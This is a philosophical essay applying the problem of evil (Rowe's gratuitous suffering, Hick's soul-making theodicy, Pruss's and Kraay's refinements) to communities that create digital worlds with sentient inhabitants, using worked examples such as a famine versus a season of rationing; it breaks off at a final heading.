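# Gratuitous suffering as a test of permissible hardship in digital worlds

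## Created minds, designed hardship and the problem of evil

Gratuitous suffering is suffering that someone could have prevented without losing a greater good or allowing something equally bad or worse. The philosopher William Rowe used the idea to test belief in God, since a perfectly good and all-powerful maker should have left none of it in the world. The same idea could be used to judge people who make digital worlds. If computers can one day run environments whose inhabitants feel pain, the builders will decide how much pain there is, and some of them will defend it as necessary for courage, compassion or achievement. A rule shared by many communities might forbid any suffering that isn't required for an attainable good, meaning one the builders could bring about with the means they have, but someone would have to work out which suffering that is.

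A digital world is a computer-run environment with laws and starting conditions set by its creators, who may be one person, a group or a whole community. A created mind is an inhabitant they created there who can fare well or badly. Designed hardship is suffering, or exposure to it, that the creators build into the world or knowingly leave in.

Barry Dainton's *Natural evil* describes several kinds of artificial world. In some, machines generate the inhabitants' consciousness. In others, a neural interface feeds a complete false environment to a person with an ordinary biological brain. Others are physical replicas, like the giant television set in the film *The Truman Show*. Created minds in the sense above belong to the first kind. A person connected through an interface can suffer just as badly, but the makers of the world did not make that person.

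Dainton starts from Iain Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), in which machines run virtual heavens tailored to their residents' tastes and virtual hells where billions of conscious inhabitants are tormented for vast stretches of subjective time. The hells can be condemned without a subtle test. The harder cases are worlds between these extremes, such as one with storms, failed harvests and grief, whose creators defend these hardships by pointing to how brave its people have become.

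The number of created minds could be very large. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations, and that a planet-sized computer built on designs already understood could perform about 10^42 operations per second. Such a computer could therefore run the simulation in one second with less than a millionth of its capacity. Even if these rough estimates are wrong by several orders of magnitude, anyone who can create one mind can probably create billions.

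Whether such minds could be conscious is unsettled. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, call it a matter of great uncertainty. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, varied their assumptions and obtained illustrative assessments of current language models from below 0.01 to about 0.8. That range shows how much the assumptions matter, but it is not an estimate of the true probability. The ethical question arises only if some digital minds can suffer, and everything below assumes that they can.

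### The problem of evil and Hick's answer

A deity that is all-good, all-knowing and all-powerful would not want evil, would be aware of it and could remove it. In *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Christophe Facal (2024) draws the usual conclusion from the existence of evil, which has a strong and a weak form. Either no such deity exists, or the evil in the world at least makes its existence less probable.

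Philosophers distinguish moral evils, which people commit, such as murder and torture, from natural evils, such as disease and earthquakes. A theodicy is an account of the reasons that would justify a good creator in allowing these evils. The best-known theodicy for moral evils appeals to free will. It holds that a world of free agents is worth having, and that God cannot both leave people free and guarantee that they never do wrong. This explains natural evils much less well. Facal's example is the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which killed around 12,000 people together with the fires and tsunamis that followed. No human choice caused the earthquake. It resulted from the laws of nature, so the complaint is against whoever chose those laws.

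John Hick, a British philosopher of religion, had an answer for natural evil too. In *Philosophy of Religion* (1963), he suggests that if human beings are unfinished, the world might be a place of "soul-making", where free persons develop a mature character by dealing with real tasks and dangers. He accuses the sceptic of picturing God as a man building a cage for a pet, which should be as comfortable as possible because the pet is already complete, and our world is not that comfortable. In the later *Evil and the God of Love*, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick (1922—2012)*, Hick replaces the pet with a child, whose upbringing has purposes beyond immediate pleasure.

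Hick supports this claim by imagining a world with no possibility of pain. A murderer's knife would turn to paper, a falling climber would float to the ground, and a robbed bank's vault would refill. The laws of nature would have to be suspended whenever harm threatened, so gravity would hold at some moments and lapse at others, and science would have no stable order to study. Since nobody could harm anybody, the idea of a wrong action would lose its meaning. Courage would have no point without danger, and nobody would have reason to be generous, because nobody could be in need. Such a world might be very pleasant, but Hick concludes that it would be the worst possible one for forming character.

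Hick calls this a negative theodicy and admits that it cannot show that each instance of pain serves a good purpose, only that a painless paradise would defeat the purpose of soul-making. A world could therefore contain much less pain than ours without being a painless paradise. Dainton mentions that elephants carry twenty copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, while humans have one, and that cancers kill around 80,000 children a year. A creator could give humans the elephant's protection without suspending gravity or turning bullets into air. Hick says that a world without our particular trials would need others in their place, which is a reason to keep some hardship but not to think that the present amount or kind is right.

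A more direct objection is that a creator could make people brave and kind from the start. Hick's reply can rest on either of two assumptions, which EBSCO's *Evil and the God of Love by John Hick* distinguishes. The first is the metaphysical claim that persons cannot be created morally perfect, because moral perfection has to come through their own uncompelled responses. The second is the value judgement that someone who has become good by meeting and mastering temptations is good in a richer way than someone created good. Hick holds that "human goodness slowly built up through personal histories of moral effort" is valuable enough to justify the long process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* notes that this judgement is awkward for a believer, since God's own virtues are not acquired and presumably are not second-rate.

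The choice between these assumptions matters more for a creator of digital worlds than it did for Hick. If the metaphysical claim is true, engineering cannot produce a virtuous mind without a history, so a creator who wants virtuous minds must give them one. If only the value claim is true, the creator could make kind and courageous inhabitants without hardship, and would be putting them through it for the added value of earned virtue. A creator might also let one mind earn its character and then copy it. The copies would have the virtue, and even the memory of the struggle, without having lived through it. Hick did not have to consider whether such virtue counts as earned.

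### Many communities, one enforcer

Somebody has to apply rules about suffering, which is awkward where communities otherwise run themselves. Robert Nozick described such an arrangement in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ too much, and societies are too complex, for any planner to design the one best pattern of life, so he proposed a framework in which many communities could each try a different pattern. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes the result as a "community of communities" in which the framework protects everyone's rights, including the capacity to join different voluntary associations, and leaves the rest to the members. A strict monastery and a colony of pleasure-seekers could both exist under it, provided neither forces anyone to join.

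Nozick identified this framework with the minimal state, which does little except protect people against violations of their rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* compares it to a business with clients, since it has no legislature, holds no elections and levies no taxes. Its powers over rival protection agencies depend on the risk they pose. It may suppress agencies that set out to violate rights or recklessly endanger them, but it has no grounds to object to those whose procedures are about as safe as its own. Where the risk is moderate, it may forbid the risky procedure but must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. Nothing can compensate for some injuries, such as killing or lifelong enslavement, so nobody can buy permission to inflict them. Nozick had human clients in mind, but an enforcer protecting created minds would face a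 similar range of cases, with Banks's hells at one end and many arguable worlds in the middle.

Not everyone thinks a state could stay so small. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports two objections from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas. Taxes to pay for the minimal state might make communities that produce little surplus unviable, and a state that guarantees the right to leave a community has to keep deciding what that guarantee involves. The first objection may not apply if Nozick's state levies no taxes. The second is harder to answer, and it would apply to any enforcer of a common rule, because even a short guarantee can require a great deal of interpretation. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation*, a later version of the idea, treats the dispute over whether to have a minimal state or none as largely a distraction. It recasts the framework as a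 practical strategy for opening up markets in governance, in which people find or found the community that suits them.

Both versions rely on people being able to choose. A member who hates the monastery can leave, which gives the abbot a reason to treat members well. A created mind never chose its community, may not know that others exist, and can leave only if its creators made that possible. The freedom to leave therefore fails to protect the inhabitants with the least power, and they need another safeguard. One candidate is a welfare floor, a minimum standard of treatment that every community must give the minds it creates, however it arranges its other affairs. The body that applies this floor, the enforcer, might be a superintelligent system, an AI far more capable than any human.

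Moral progress might not make the enforcer unnecessary. Bostrom considered the possibility that all advanced civilisations come to see simulating their ancestors as wrong because of the suffering it inflicts, and gave two reasons for doubting that this would stop the practice. First, people generally regard the existence of the human race as a great good despite its suffering, so it is not obvious that creating such a race is immoral. Second, even if everyone agreed that it was immoral, a civilisation would still need a social structure that could effectively ban it everywhere, because a few dissenters with large computers could otherwise create most of the suffering. Bostrom's doubt about the ethics matters as much as the point about enforcement, because it supports a rule that distinguishes among worlds containing pain rather than a flat ban on all of them.

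### From excusing God to judging creators

Philosophers first brought simulators into the problem of evil as a defence of God. Dainton asks us to suppose that our own world is artificial. The simulators who set its parameters would then be responsible for earthquakes and cancers, much as designers are responsible for the violence in a video game. These apparent natural evils would be moral evils, and the free-will theodicy could cover them on the grounds that God allowed the simulators their freedom and they misused it.

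Dustin Crummett (2020), in *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, places this solution in an old family of theodicies that blame natural evil on the wrongdoing of creatures, whether demons or the first human sinners. Crummett thinks blaming simulators has an advantage over blaming demons. Physicists have argued that the laws of nature need very precise values for life to be possible. An indecisive struggle between angels and demons over those laws would be very unlikely to produce such values, but programmers could have chosen them. Crummett also allows that the programmers need not have been cruel, since they may not have realised that their inhabitants would be conscious. They would still have been reckless, because they must have known there was some chance of it.

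The free will defence shifts the blame for suffering in a simulation from God to the simulators. Free will may explain why God lets them act, but it does not justify what they do, just as a murderer's freedom does not justify the murder.

Facal argues that the problem of evil applies to any maker of worlds, not only a deity, because any such maker is accountable for the pointless suffering their world contains. Simulators would have nearly complete power over their simulation and nearly complete knowledge of it, so if they leave pointless suffering there, the likely explanation is that they do not care enough. But Facal thinks they would probably be benevolent, because only a highly cooperative civilisation could build such a simulation, and cooperative civilisations extend moral concern to more and more kinds of beings. Since our world is full of pointless suffering, Facal concludes that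 it is probably not a simulation.

The weakest part of Facal's argument is its claim about benevolence. The evidence for a widening moral circle, which includes declining homicide, the abolition of slavery and the spread of the vote, comes from one species and gives little support for a conclusion about every civilisation capable of building a universe. But the claim that any world-maker is answerable for pointless suffering does not depend on that conclusion, or on whether we live in a simulation. It applies most plainly to creators whose existence nobody doubts. When a known community runs a world full of misery, the misery can count only against what the community has done, so the question is no longer whether a good creator exists but what a creator may do.

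Unlike God, a digital creator has limited power, limited knowledge, and purposes that other people can ask about. These differences affect the answer.

Unlike an omnipotent God, a community that creates a digital world has limited hardware and skill, and it cannot fairly be blamed for failing to build a world beyond its means. Within the world it does build, however, its power is enormous. Bostrom imagines simulators who break their world's physical laws at will, edit the inhabitants' brain states, or skip back a few seconds and run events again. Creators with these tools could hardly say that they were unable to stop a plague. They could still give Hick's reason for not intervening, that constant rescue would destroy the stable order in which character forms, but they would then have to show that stopping this plague would do so.

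Dainton points out that makers who are less than omniscient may be unable to predict how a complex world will develop, and may have to build it and watch. So a creator may not know in advance whether a harsh climate will produce solidarity or despair. Ignorance is a much poorer excuse once the world is running, since a simulation that its makers cannot observe would be useless for almost any purpose. Facal suggests that decent simulators would build in automatic stops, which halt the world if suffering passes some threshold. Including them looks close to a basic duty of care for a finite creator, though God would not need them, knowing the outcome beforehand.

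Believers have often replied to the problem of evil that human beings should not expect to grasp God's reasons. A community that runs a digital world can be asked for its reasons, which may have nothing to do with soul-making. Dainton and Facal mention research, entertainment and help with decisions as likely motives. Once other people know the purpose, they can look for a less painful way to serve it. Facal imagines simulators who let a world suffer to learn how to prevent a pandemic in their own, and replies that they could have designed inhabitants who were not sentient. Whether that is feasible for a given study is an engineering question, and the creators would have to answer it with their designs open to inspection.

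## What makes suffering gratuitous

Rowe set out the argument in 1979, in a paper called "The Problem of Evil and Some Varieties of Atheism". It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some intense suffering occurs that an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented without losing a greater good or allowing something equally bad or worse.
2. An all-knowing, wholly good being would prevent any intense suffering it could, unless prevention carried one of those costs.
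3. Therefore no all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good being exists.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its premises. To support the first, Rowe describes lightning starting a fire in a remote forest. The fire traps a fawn and burns it horribly, and the fawn lies in agony for several days before it dies. Rowe (2006), in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, remarks that nobody credits fawns with free will. Alston (1991), in *The Inductive Argument from Evil and the Human Cognitive Condition*, grants that nobody could seriously suppose God allowed the agony to build the fawn's character. If no one finds the body, the death doesn't move anyone to compassion either.

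Rowe argued that it is reasonable to believe the fawn's suffering was pointless, though he did not claim to prove it, since some good might depend on that suffering in a way nobody sees. He thought it more reasonable still to believe that at least some of the countless similar cases are pointless, and one such case would be enough for his argument.

Most people on both sides accept the second premise. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1999), in *Is Theism Compatible with Gratuitous Evil?*, explain its appeal by asking why God would permit a particular horror if he could get what he wants without it or anything comparably bad. They quote Stephen Wykstra, a critic of Rowe, who thought denying the premise would amount to saying God might allow suffering because he enjoys it or doesn't care. Facal relies on the same idea in suspecting that simulators who leave pointless suffering in their world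 do not care enough.

### The terms of the definition

Suffering is gratuitous, in Rowe's sense, if an omnipotent, omniscient being could have prevented it without losing some greater good or permitting some evil equally bad or worse. Anyone using this definition to judge a creator would first need to clarify its terms.

Whether suffering is gratuitous depends partly on who could have prevented it. Rowe has an omnipotent being in mind, and the answer can change for a weaker one. Inman (2013), in *Gratuitous Evil Unmotivated*, imagines a young child with advanced cancer, whose parents could prevent the pain of radiation and chemotherapy by refusing the treatment. If a pill would also cure the child, they ought not to choose the chemotherapy. The pain of treatment is therefore gratuitous if such a pill is available, but not otherwise. An omnipotent being could always cure the child without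 that pain, but a digital creator is limited by its tools. The definition therefore has to refer to what that creator could have prevented with them, and the verdict on a given hardship may change as the tools improve.

A creator can also prevent suffering through the design of a world, not only by stepping in at the last moment. In *On Necessary Gratuitous Evils*, Almeida (2020) lists several ways God could keep a city from flooding. God could command the water to stop, make a world whose rivers never flood, or make a world without the city. A digital creator has some version of each option before the world starts running, but fewer options afterwards. Leaving out the city prevents the flood only by giving up all the good in the citizens' lives, and that loss has to count against this option.

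The good must also be "greater", which on Rowe's wording means greater than the suffering. Almeida shows that this condition, read literally, excuses far too much. For any toothache, we can imagine an enormous, happy world that contains it. That world is a greater good than the toothache is an evil, and it could not exist exactly as described without the toothache. Preventing the toothache would therefore mean losing a greater good, so the toothache is not gratuitous. By the same reasoning, no evil would be gratuitous, even if we could make things better by preventing it.

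Almeida adopts the Howard-Snyders' remedy, which counts suffering as gratuitous if God could prevent it without making things worse overall. This definition compares whole outcomes, so pointing to something valuable that comes with the suffering is no longer enough to show that it isn't gratuitous. Almeida argues that almost every evil is gratuitous under this definition, because an omnipotent being can nearly always find a world at least as good without it. Almeida doesn't find this conclusion implausible. A creator with limited hardware and skill has far fewer worlds to choose from, so the conclusion doesn't automatically apply to digital worlds.

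The phrase "equally bad or worse" covers suffering that a creator can prevent only by allowing other suffering at least as bad. If the creators can keep a flood out of one valley only by sending it into another that is just as crowded, the flood is not gratuitous, even if nothing good ever comes of it. Alston raises a related case, in which a good requires one of several equally bad hardships, but any of them would do. No particular hardship is then necessary, because another could have replaced it, yet it would be strange to call the one that occurs gratuitous. Alston's solution is not to count a hardship as gratuitous if it belongs to such a group.

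A fuller statement by Rowe, which Pruss (2026), in *Rowe's argument from evil revisited*, sets out, seems to allow for this. It lists three exceptions, and Pruss drops one because another already covers it. The remaining two excuse an evil if:

- some greater good is obtainable only by permitting this evil or one equally bad or worse, or
- preventing this evil would mean permitting one equally bad or worse.

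Under the first of these exceptions, a good does not justify a hardship if a milder one would have achieved the same good. Rowe's definition therefore already includes the idea of a gentler route, which is a way to reach the same good, or nearly the same good, with less suffering.

### Pointless events and pointless permission

*God and gratuitous evil (Part I)* (Kraay 2016) distinguishes two conceptions of gratuitous evil. The first concerns the event, and counts an evil as gratuitous if its occurrence is not necessary for some sufficiently greater good. The second concerns the decision to allow the event, and counts an evil as gratuitous if God knows beforehand that he could certainly or probably prevent it in a way that would make the world better overall. The distinction is needed because an event can be pointless even though someone had good reason to allow it.

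Kraay describes cases in which a wrong is pointless but God's permission of it is not, and the reverse. In a case of the first kind, a person freely does something wrong that serves no greater good, and God could stop it only by overriding the person's free will, which would make the world worse overall. Kraay argues that the wrong is still unnecessary, because the wrongdoer could have refrained or a bystander could have stepped in, and the world might have been better for it.

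The reverse can happen if God knows only how likely various outcomes are. Suppose he knows that preventing an evil would probably improve the world, but the evil turns out to be necessary for a greater good. Permitting it was then unjustified given what he knew, even though the evil was not pointless.

A rule for creators has to be mainly about what they permit. A community that makes free inhabitants is responsible only for the thefts among them that it could have prevented without sacrificing too much. If it forecasts that an epidemic will do nothing except kill, and lets the epidemic run, an unexpected medical breakthrough afterwards does not justify the decision. Philosophers of religion have reached a similar view about God. Michael Peterson argued that God could permit evils whose occurrence is pointless. Kraay reports that the most common objection was that Peterson had addressed the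 wrong arguments, because arguments about evils that are pointless to permit are much stronger.

Gratuitous evil can be defined so that nobody could deny the second premise. Kraay mentions one such definition, on which an evil is gratuitous if God could not permit it without falling short in power, knowledge or goodness. This makes the premise true by definition, but it doesn't help an enforcer work out which evils a good creator would permit. Rhoda (2010), in *Gratuitous evil and divine providence*, defends a definition intended to make the premise uncontroversial among believers. Hasker, in *Defining 'gratuitous evil'*, doubts that any such premise could be both uncontroversial and useful.

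### Pruss's revision

Pruss's post of March 2026 begins with an ambiguity in the words "there is some greater good". Suppose God gives Alice a free choice between a great moral good and a tiny moral evil. God cannot guarantee what she will freely choose, or know it in advance, but she is very likely to choose well. Suppose also that choosing well is much more valuable when one is free to do wrong. Alice chooses the evil. It seems reasonable to say that this evil is not gratuitous, because God could have prevented it only by withholding the opportunity for something much better. But the great good never came about, so preventing the evil would not have lost any actual good.

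For many years Pruss thought this was a counterexample to Rowe. He now suggests that Rowe may have meant possible goods, or types of good, in which case a good that might have existed excuses Alice's evil. As weak support, Pruss notes that the evil in Rowe's phrase "some evil equally bad or worse" is clearly a possible one, and that it would be tidy to treat goods the same way. This reading fits less well with Rowe's later work, at least as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* describes it. In that work, a good can justify God in permitting the suffering only if the good comes about at some time.

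Alston handled the same difficulty differently. If God sends someone suffering to turn them from wrongdoing and they ignore the suffering, it produces no good response. Alston takes the relevant good to be the greatest possible chance of salvation, which the person receives whether or not they use it. This chance is an actual good, so Alston doesn't need to appeal to goods that never existed.

For a creator of digital worlds, both solutions need a limit. A famine that might have produced solidarity, but produced hoarding and murder instead, could be a reasonable gamble that failed or a reckless one. Counting merely possible goods in full would excuse every gamble, because some wonderful result is always possible. The natural limit is probability, which Kraay's second conception already includes. If a famine were certain to do 8 units of harm and had an even chance of producing solidarity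 worth 12, the creators could expect a good of 6, which is less than the harm.

Pruss's other objection concerns a mixed case. Suppose that:

- permitting a certain evil, with a value of −11, makes possible a good worth 10 that is obtainable in no other way
- the only way to prevent the evil is to permit a different one, with a value of −3, and lose the good.

Permitting the original evil gives a total of 10 − 11 = −1, and preventing it gives a worse total of −3. The evil should therefore not count as gratuitous, but neither of Rowe's exceptions covers it. The good does not outweigh the evil, because 10 is less than 11, and the replacement evil, at −3, is not as bad as the original, at −11. Each exception considered separately covers only one harm of prevention, either losing the good or causing the replacement evil, but here only the two harms together outweigh the benefit.

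Pruss finds it hard to think of real cases in which a lost good and a new harm have to be added together, and suspects that they would have to involve promises made by God. Such cases are easier to find for creators who are not omnipotent. Suppose an epidemic is spreading in a digital world and the inhabitants are close to a discovery that depends on studying it. The creators can stop the epidemic only by restoring the world to an earlier state, which erases the research and months of everyone's memories. Creators with imprecise tools may meet many such cases, because those tools often have side effects.

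Pruss could have added the mixed case as another exception, but worried that such a complicated list would probably still miss something. Pruss instead proposes a single condition: an evil is not gratuitous if some possible scenario in which God permits it is at least as good as any possible scenario in which God prevents it. Pruss argues that an evil that meets this condition will also satisfy one of Rowe's exceptions, or something very close to the mixed case, but does not work out the last part in detail.

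For simplicity, Pruss assumes there are only finitely many scenarios. This is doubtful for God, who might always be able to make a slightly better world, but quite realistic for a creator with fixed computing power. Pruss also considers a good that exactly cancels the evil it depends on. A morally perfect being would plausibly prevent such an evil, because there is a presumption in favour of preventing evils. Pruss therefore assumes that having neither is better than having both.

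Another feature of the condition is less suited to digital worlds. The condition requires only that some scenario with the evil be good enough, even if that scenario never occurs. Pruss points out that a defender of God can exploit this, because it is hard to rule out every one of a vast range of scenarios. A digital creator could exploit it more easily, by describing an improbable golden age that might have followed the famine. When we judge a creator, it makes more sense to compare the results the creator could reasonably expect with the hardship to those they could reasonably expect without it.

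### A famine and a season of rationing

Suppose a community can build one of two worlds that differ only in the scarcity their inhabitants face. World A has a famine, whose suffering has a value of −8. The survivors learn to share and look after one another, and this solidarity has a value of +12. World B instead has a season of rationing, whose suffering has a value of −3, and it produces the same solidarity. The total value is +4 for World A and +9 for World B.

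If the community builds World A, it can truthfully say that the famine produced a good greater than the suffering, which shows that World A is better than nothing. But the famine is still gratuitous, because the community could have built World B, where rationing, a much milder hardship, would have produced the solidarity without a famine or anything equally bad.

Now suppose that rationing produces less solidarity than famine does, so that World B's good is lower. The total for World A remains +4.

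| Solidarity in World B | Total for World B | Famine on Rowe's wording | Famine if we compare whole outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +12 | +9 | gratuitous | gratuitous |
| +9 | +6 | not gratuitous | gratuitous |
| +7 | +4 | not gratuitous | tie |
| +6 | +3 | not gratuitous | not gratuitous |

The two methods disagree when World B's solidarity is worth +9. The full +12 is then available only through the famine, and 12 is greater than 8, so the famine is not gratuitous on a literal reading of Rowe's wording. Comparing whole outcomes gives the more sensible answer, that World B is better by 2 points, because a creator who chose World A would be accepting 5 points of extra suffering for 3 points of extra solidarity.

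At +7 the totals are equal. The famine just meets Pruss's condition as worded, because World A is at least as good as World B, but it fails the Howard-Snyders' version, because the creators could have prevented it without making things worse. Extending Pruss's presumption against evil to this case would also favour World B, which reaches the same total with less suffering. At +6 the famine meets every version of the condition, as long as these are the only two worlds available.

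The size of the good therefore matters less than the difference between the two worlds. World A involves 5 more points of suffering than World B, so its solidarity has to be worth at least 5 points more. In general, if G stands for the good in each world and S for the amount of suffering, A is at least as good as B when

G(A) − G(B) ≥ S(A) − S(B).

The extra good has to be at least as large as the extra suffering. A creator can't show this just by arguing that solidarity is valuable, because rationing would also have produced some solidarity, and only the amount beyond that counts as extra good.

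The verdict can also depend on very small differences. If we value World B's solidarity at 7.1, the famine is gratuitous, and if we value it at 6.9, it isn't. Nobody can measure solidarity that finely, and a community that wants to keep its famine has a reason to lower the estimate for the gentler world. The verdict is much more secure if both worlds produce the same solidarity. World B then has less suffering for the same benefit, whether that solidarity is worth 12, 50 or 2, so an enforcer could judge the famine gratuitous without deciding what solidarity is worth.

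World A, with its famine, must also be at least as good as every alternative. Suppose the community could build a World C with no scarcity, where people form weaker bonds, worth +5, by building and performing things together. World C's total of +5 is higher than World A's +4, so the famine is gratuitous even if only rationing would have produced the +6. Defenders of the famine therefore have to consider every world the community could have built, because a single better one is enough to make the famine gratuitous.

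### Goods that cannot be compared

This arithmetic assumes that we can measure famine, solidarity and music on one scale. Pruss makes the same assumption for simplicity, but admits to being worried about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures them, though we may still be able to say which is better. They are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good.

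The usual argument for incomparability comes from Joseph Raz, who imagines a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. Adding a little pay to the legal career doesn't seem to make it better than the musical one, as it would if the two were equal, so apparently they aren't equal either. Some philosophers reply that it is merely vague which career is better, and others think there is a further relation, such as being "on a par".

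*Incommensurability, Incomparability, and God's Choice of a World* (Kraay 2011) extends this reasoning to whole worlds. In an example Kraay takes from William Mann, a woman called Teresa could serve the dying poor in Calcutta or have a great career in opera. If the two lives are incomparable, two worlds that differ only in which life she leads may be incomparable too. Kraay adds that there may be several legitimate ways to weigh a world's good features against one another, none of them privileged.

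If World A and World C are incomparable, whether the famine is allowed depends on how we word the rule. Pruss's condition requires a scenario with the famine to be at least as good as every scenario without it. World A is not at least as good as World C, so the famine counts as gratuitous. On Kraay's second conception, an evil is gratuitous only if preventing it would make the world better. World C is not better than World A, so the famine is allowed. The two rules differ in this way whenever the worlds can't be compared.

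Neither result is attractive as a general rule. Under Pruss's wording, the hardships of almost any distinctive culture could count as gratuitous, because some gentler but very different culture would usually be incomparable with it. That would leave communities little room to experiment. Under Kraay's wording, a community could defend any hardship by connecting it to a good that nobody knows how to compare with anything else. The problem is smallest when a gentler world offers the same good, as World B did at first, because we then need to compare only the amounts of suffering. Even that may be difficult if the kinds of suffering are very different.

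### Undeserved, unconsented, intense and useless suffering

Gratuitous suffering is easily confused with other kinds of suffering that people object to, such as undeserved suffering. The child with cancer in Inman's example has done nothing to deserve the pain of chemotherapy, but the pain is not gratuitous if no gentler cure exists. Deserved suffering may still be gratuitous. Suppose a thief serves ten years in a harsh prison, when one year in a decent prison would have protected the public, deterred other thieves and reformed this one just as well. The extra suffering is gratuitous unless giving people what they deserve is itself a good that requires it. Some people believe that it is, so people who agree on the definition of gratuitous suffering could still disagree about the thief.

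Whether suffering is gratuitous is also separate from whether the sufferer consented to it. A baby cannot consent to a painful operation that saves its life, yet the pain is not gratuitous if the surgeon has no better method. An adult volunteer might freely agree to a painful experiment, unaware that the researchers could have learned the same thing from a blood sample, and the pain would be gratuitous despite the consent. No created mind could consent to its own creation, so if a lack of consent made suffering gratuitous, all suffering in digital worlds would be gratuitous, and the test could not distinguish permissible hardship from impermissible hardship.

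Rowe chose intense suffering because it is the hardest kind to excuse, but Alston notes that the argument could have used anything plausibly bad in itself. Even a stubbed toe may be gratuitous, and the agony of an amputation without anaesthetic may not be, if the patient would otherwise die and no anaesthetic is available. Marilyn Adams, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls an evil horrendous if taking part in it gives reason to doubt whether the participant's life could be a great good to them on the whole. Her definition concerns what the evil does to a life, and Rowe's concerns whether anyone needed to allow it, so an evil could be horrendous and still be the least bad option available.

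Useless suffering is the kind most easily mistaken for gratuitous suffering. The famine in World A is useful because it produces solidarity, but it is gratuitous because rationing would also produce it. Nausea from chemotherapy does nothing to cure the cancer, so it is useless, but it is not gratuitous if doctors cannot give the drug without causing it. The usefulness of suffering depends on what it produces, while whether it is gratuitous also depends on what else the creators could have done.

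Kraay's *Theism, Pro-Theism, Hasker, and Gratuitous Evil* shows that a ban on gratuitous evil is logically independent of a rule that every human sufferer must benefit. A community could obey the ban while sacrificing a few inhabitants for a much larger good to everyone else. It could also follow the rule but break the ban, by generously compensating each sufferer for pain it had no need to inflict.

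### Needless instances and needless policies

Hick argued that constant rescue would destroy the stable order in which people develop. Even if that is true, a creator could usually prevent one more accident without destroying that order. Alston uses this to raise a problem for Rowe's definition. If God has a general policy of letting nature take its course, and the policy has great benefits, he could still make an exception in any particular case without losing them. Each case of suffering he allows therefore seems gratuitous by that definition. But if the policy can never justify allowing a particular case, God can never follow it.

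Kraay (2016), in *God and gratuitous evil (Part II)*, reports a comparison with applause, which would continue if any one person stopped clapping but not if everyone did. To mark this difference, Inman calls an evil token-gratuitous if permitting that particular evil is not necessary for a greater good or to prevent something equally bad or worse. An evil is type-gratuitous if neither purpose requires permitting that evil or another at least as bad. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami might have been token-gratuitous, since the world could have done without it, but not type-gratuitous if a world with stable laws has to contain some disaster at least as bad.

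Suppose, for example, that predictable laws of nature are worth 1,000 to the inhabitants of a digital world, because they can plan, learn and rely on one another's work. The same laws cause a hundred serious accidents, each with a value of −5. Preventing one accident would add 5 to the total, and nobody would notice. Preventing all hundred would make the laws so unreliable that the inhabitants would lose the whole 1,000. Never intervening gives a total of 1,000 − 500 = 500, while always intervening gives zero. Each accident is needless when considered alone, but the creators are right not to prevent them all.

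Creators may still be wrong to prevent none of the accidents. Suppose forty of them happen to small children, and rescuing only the children would reduce the value of predictability to 950. The other sixty accidents subtract 300, leaving a total of 650, which is higher than the total for never intervening. Never intervening was therefore needless, even though creators could defend that policy against a complaint about any single accident.

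Alston's solution allows God to permit an evil for the sake of a beneficial general policy, unless there are overriding reasons to make an exception. A digital creator can build such exceptions into the design from the beginning, and the resulting policy is another one to compare with the alternatives. If a child drowns in a digital well, the creators can reply that they do not interfere with physics, but they would still have to explain why they didn't adopt a policy that kept the physics and covered the wells.

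## Dysteleological suffering, and whether hardship builds or breaks people

A child who drowns in an uncovered well does not become braver or kinder, and Hick knew that soul-making had trouble explaining such deaths. In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), he called suffering of this kind dysteleological, from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose. Dysteleological suffering serves no constructive purpose, or is more than any such purpose requires, and it may destroy the sufferer.

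Hick was willing to suppose that people have to farm for their food and dig for their coal, but he asked whether they also need famines, earthquakes that kill thousands in a night, polio and cancer. In a passage that Kraay quotes, he says these evils "reach far beyond any constructive function of character training". His examples include a child who dies of meningitis, leaving the parents with nothing but an ache, and a lively, intelligent woman whose brain disease destroys her personality and who no longer recognises her closest relatives. Hick could see no gain to anyone's soul in such cases. He agreed that calamities sometimes make selfish people compassionate and shallow people thoughtful, but they can also crush people and take away whatever virtue they had.

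How much a hardship hurts is a poor guide to whether it will build or break someone. Hick distinguishes pain from suffering, which he describes as a violent or obsessive wish that one's situation were different. Soldiers wounded at the Anzio beachhead in Italy in the Second World War could welcome their wounds, because they would escape danger and go home. Mountaineers happily endure cold, hunger and injury, while other people live in comfort but despair because their lives seem to have no meaning. So a creator who knows how much pain a digital world's storms inflict still doesn't know how much its inhabitants suffer or how the storms affect their character.

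### A broken leg and a rockfall

Much dysteleological suffering is also gratuitous, but suffering can be either one without the other. Whether suffering is dysteleological depends on what it does to people, not on what else the creator could have done.

Imagine a young woman in a digital mountain village who spends a week trapped under an avalanche with a broken leg. She comes out patient, brave and much kinder to her brother. Her suffering did her good, so it was not dysteleological. But if the creators could have given her the same character through a season with the village rescue team, which is tiring and sometimes frightening but causes no serious injuries, then her week under the snow was gratuitous even though she benefited from it.

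A rockfall damages her neighbour's brain, and he spends his remaining years terrified and unable to recognise anyone. Neither he nor anybody else is better for it, so his suffering is dysteleological. It may still not be gratuitous, if accidents like rockfalls come with predictable laws and the creators have no better policy available.

Critics who point to a ruined life like his therefore have good reason to ask whether the creators could have prevented it without sacrificing too much, but they have not yet shown that this was possible. Neither term settles the further question of whether it is fair to the neighbour to run such a world at all.

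### How much hardship is too much?

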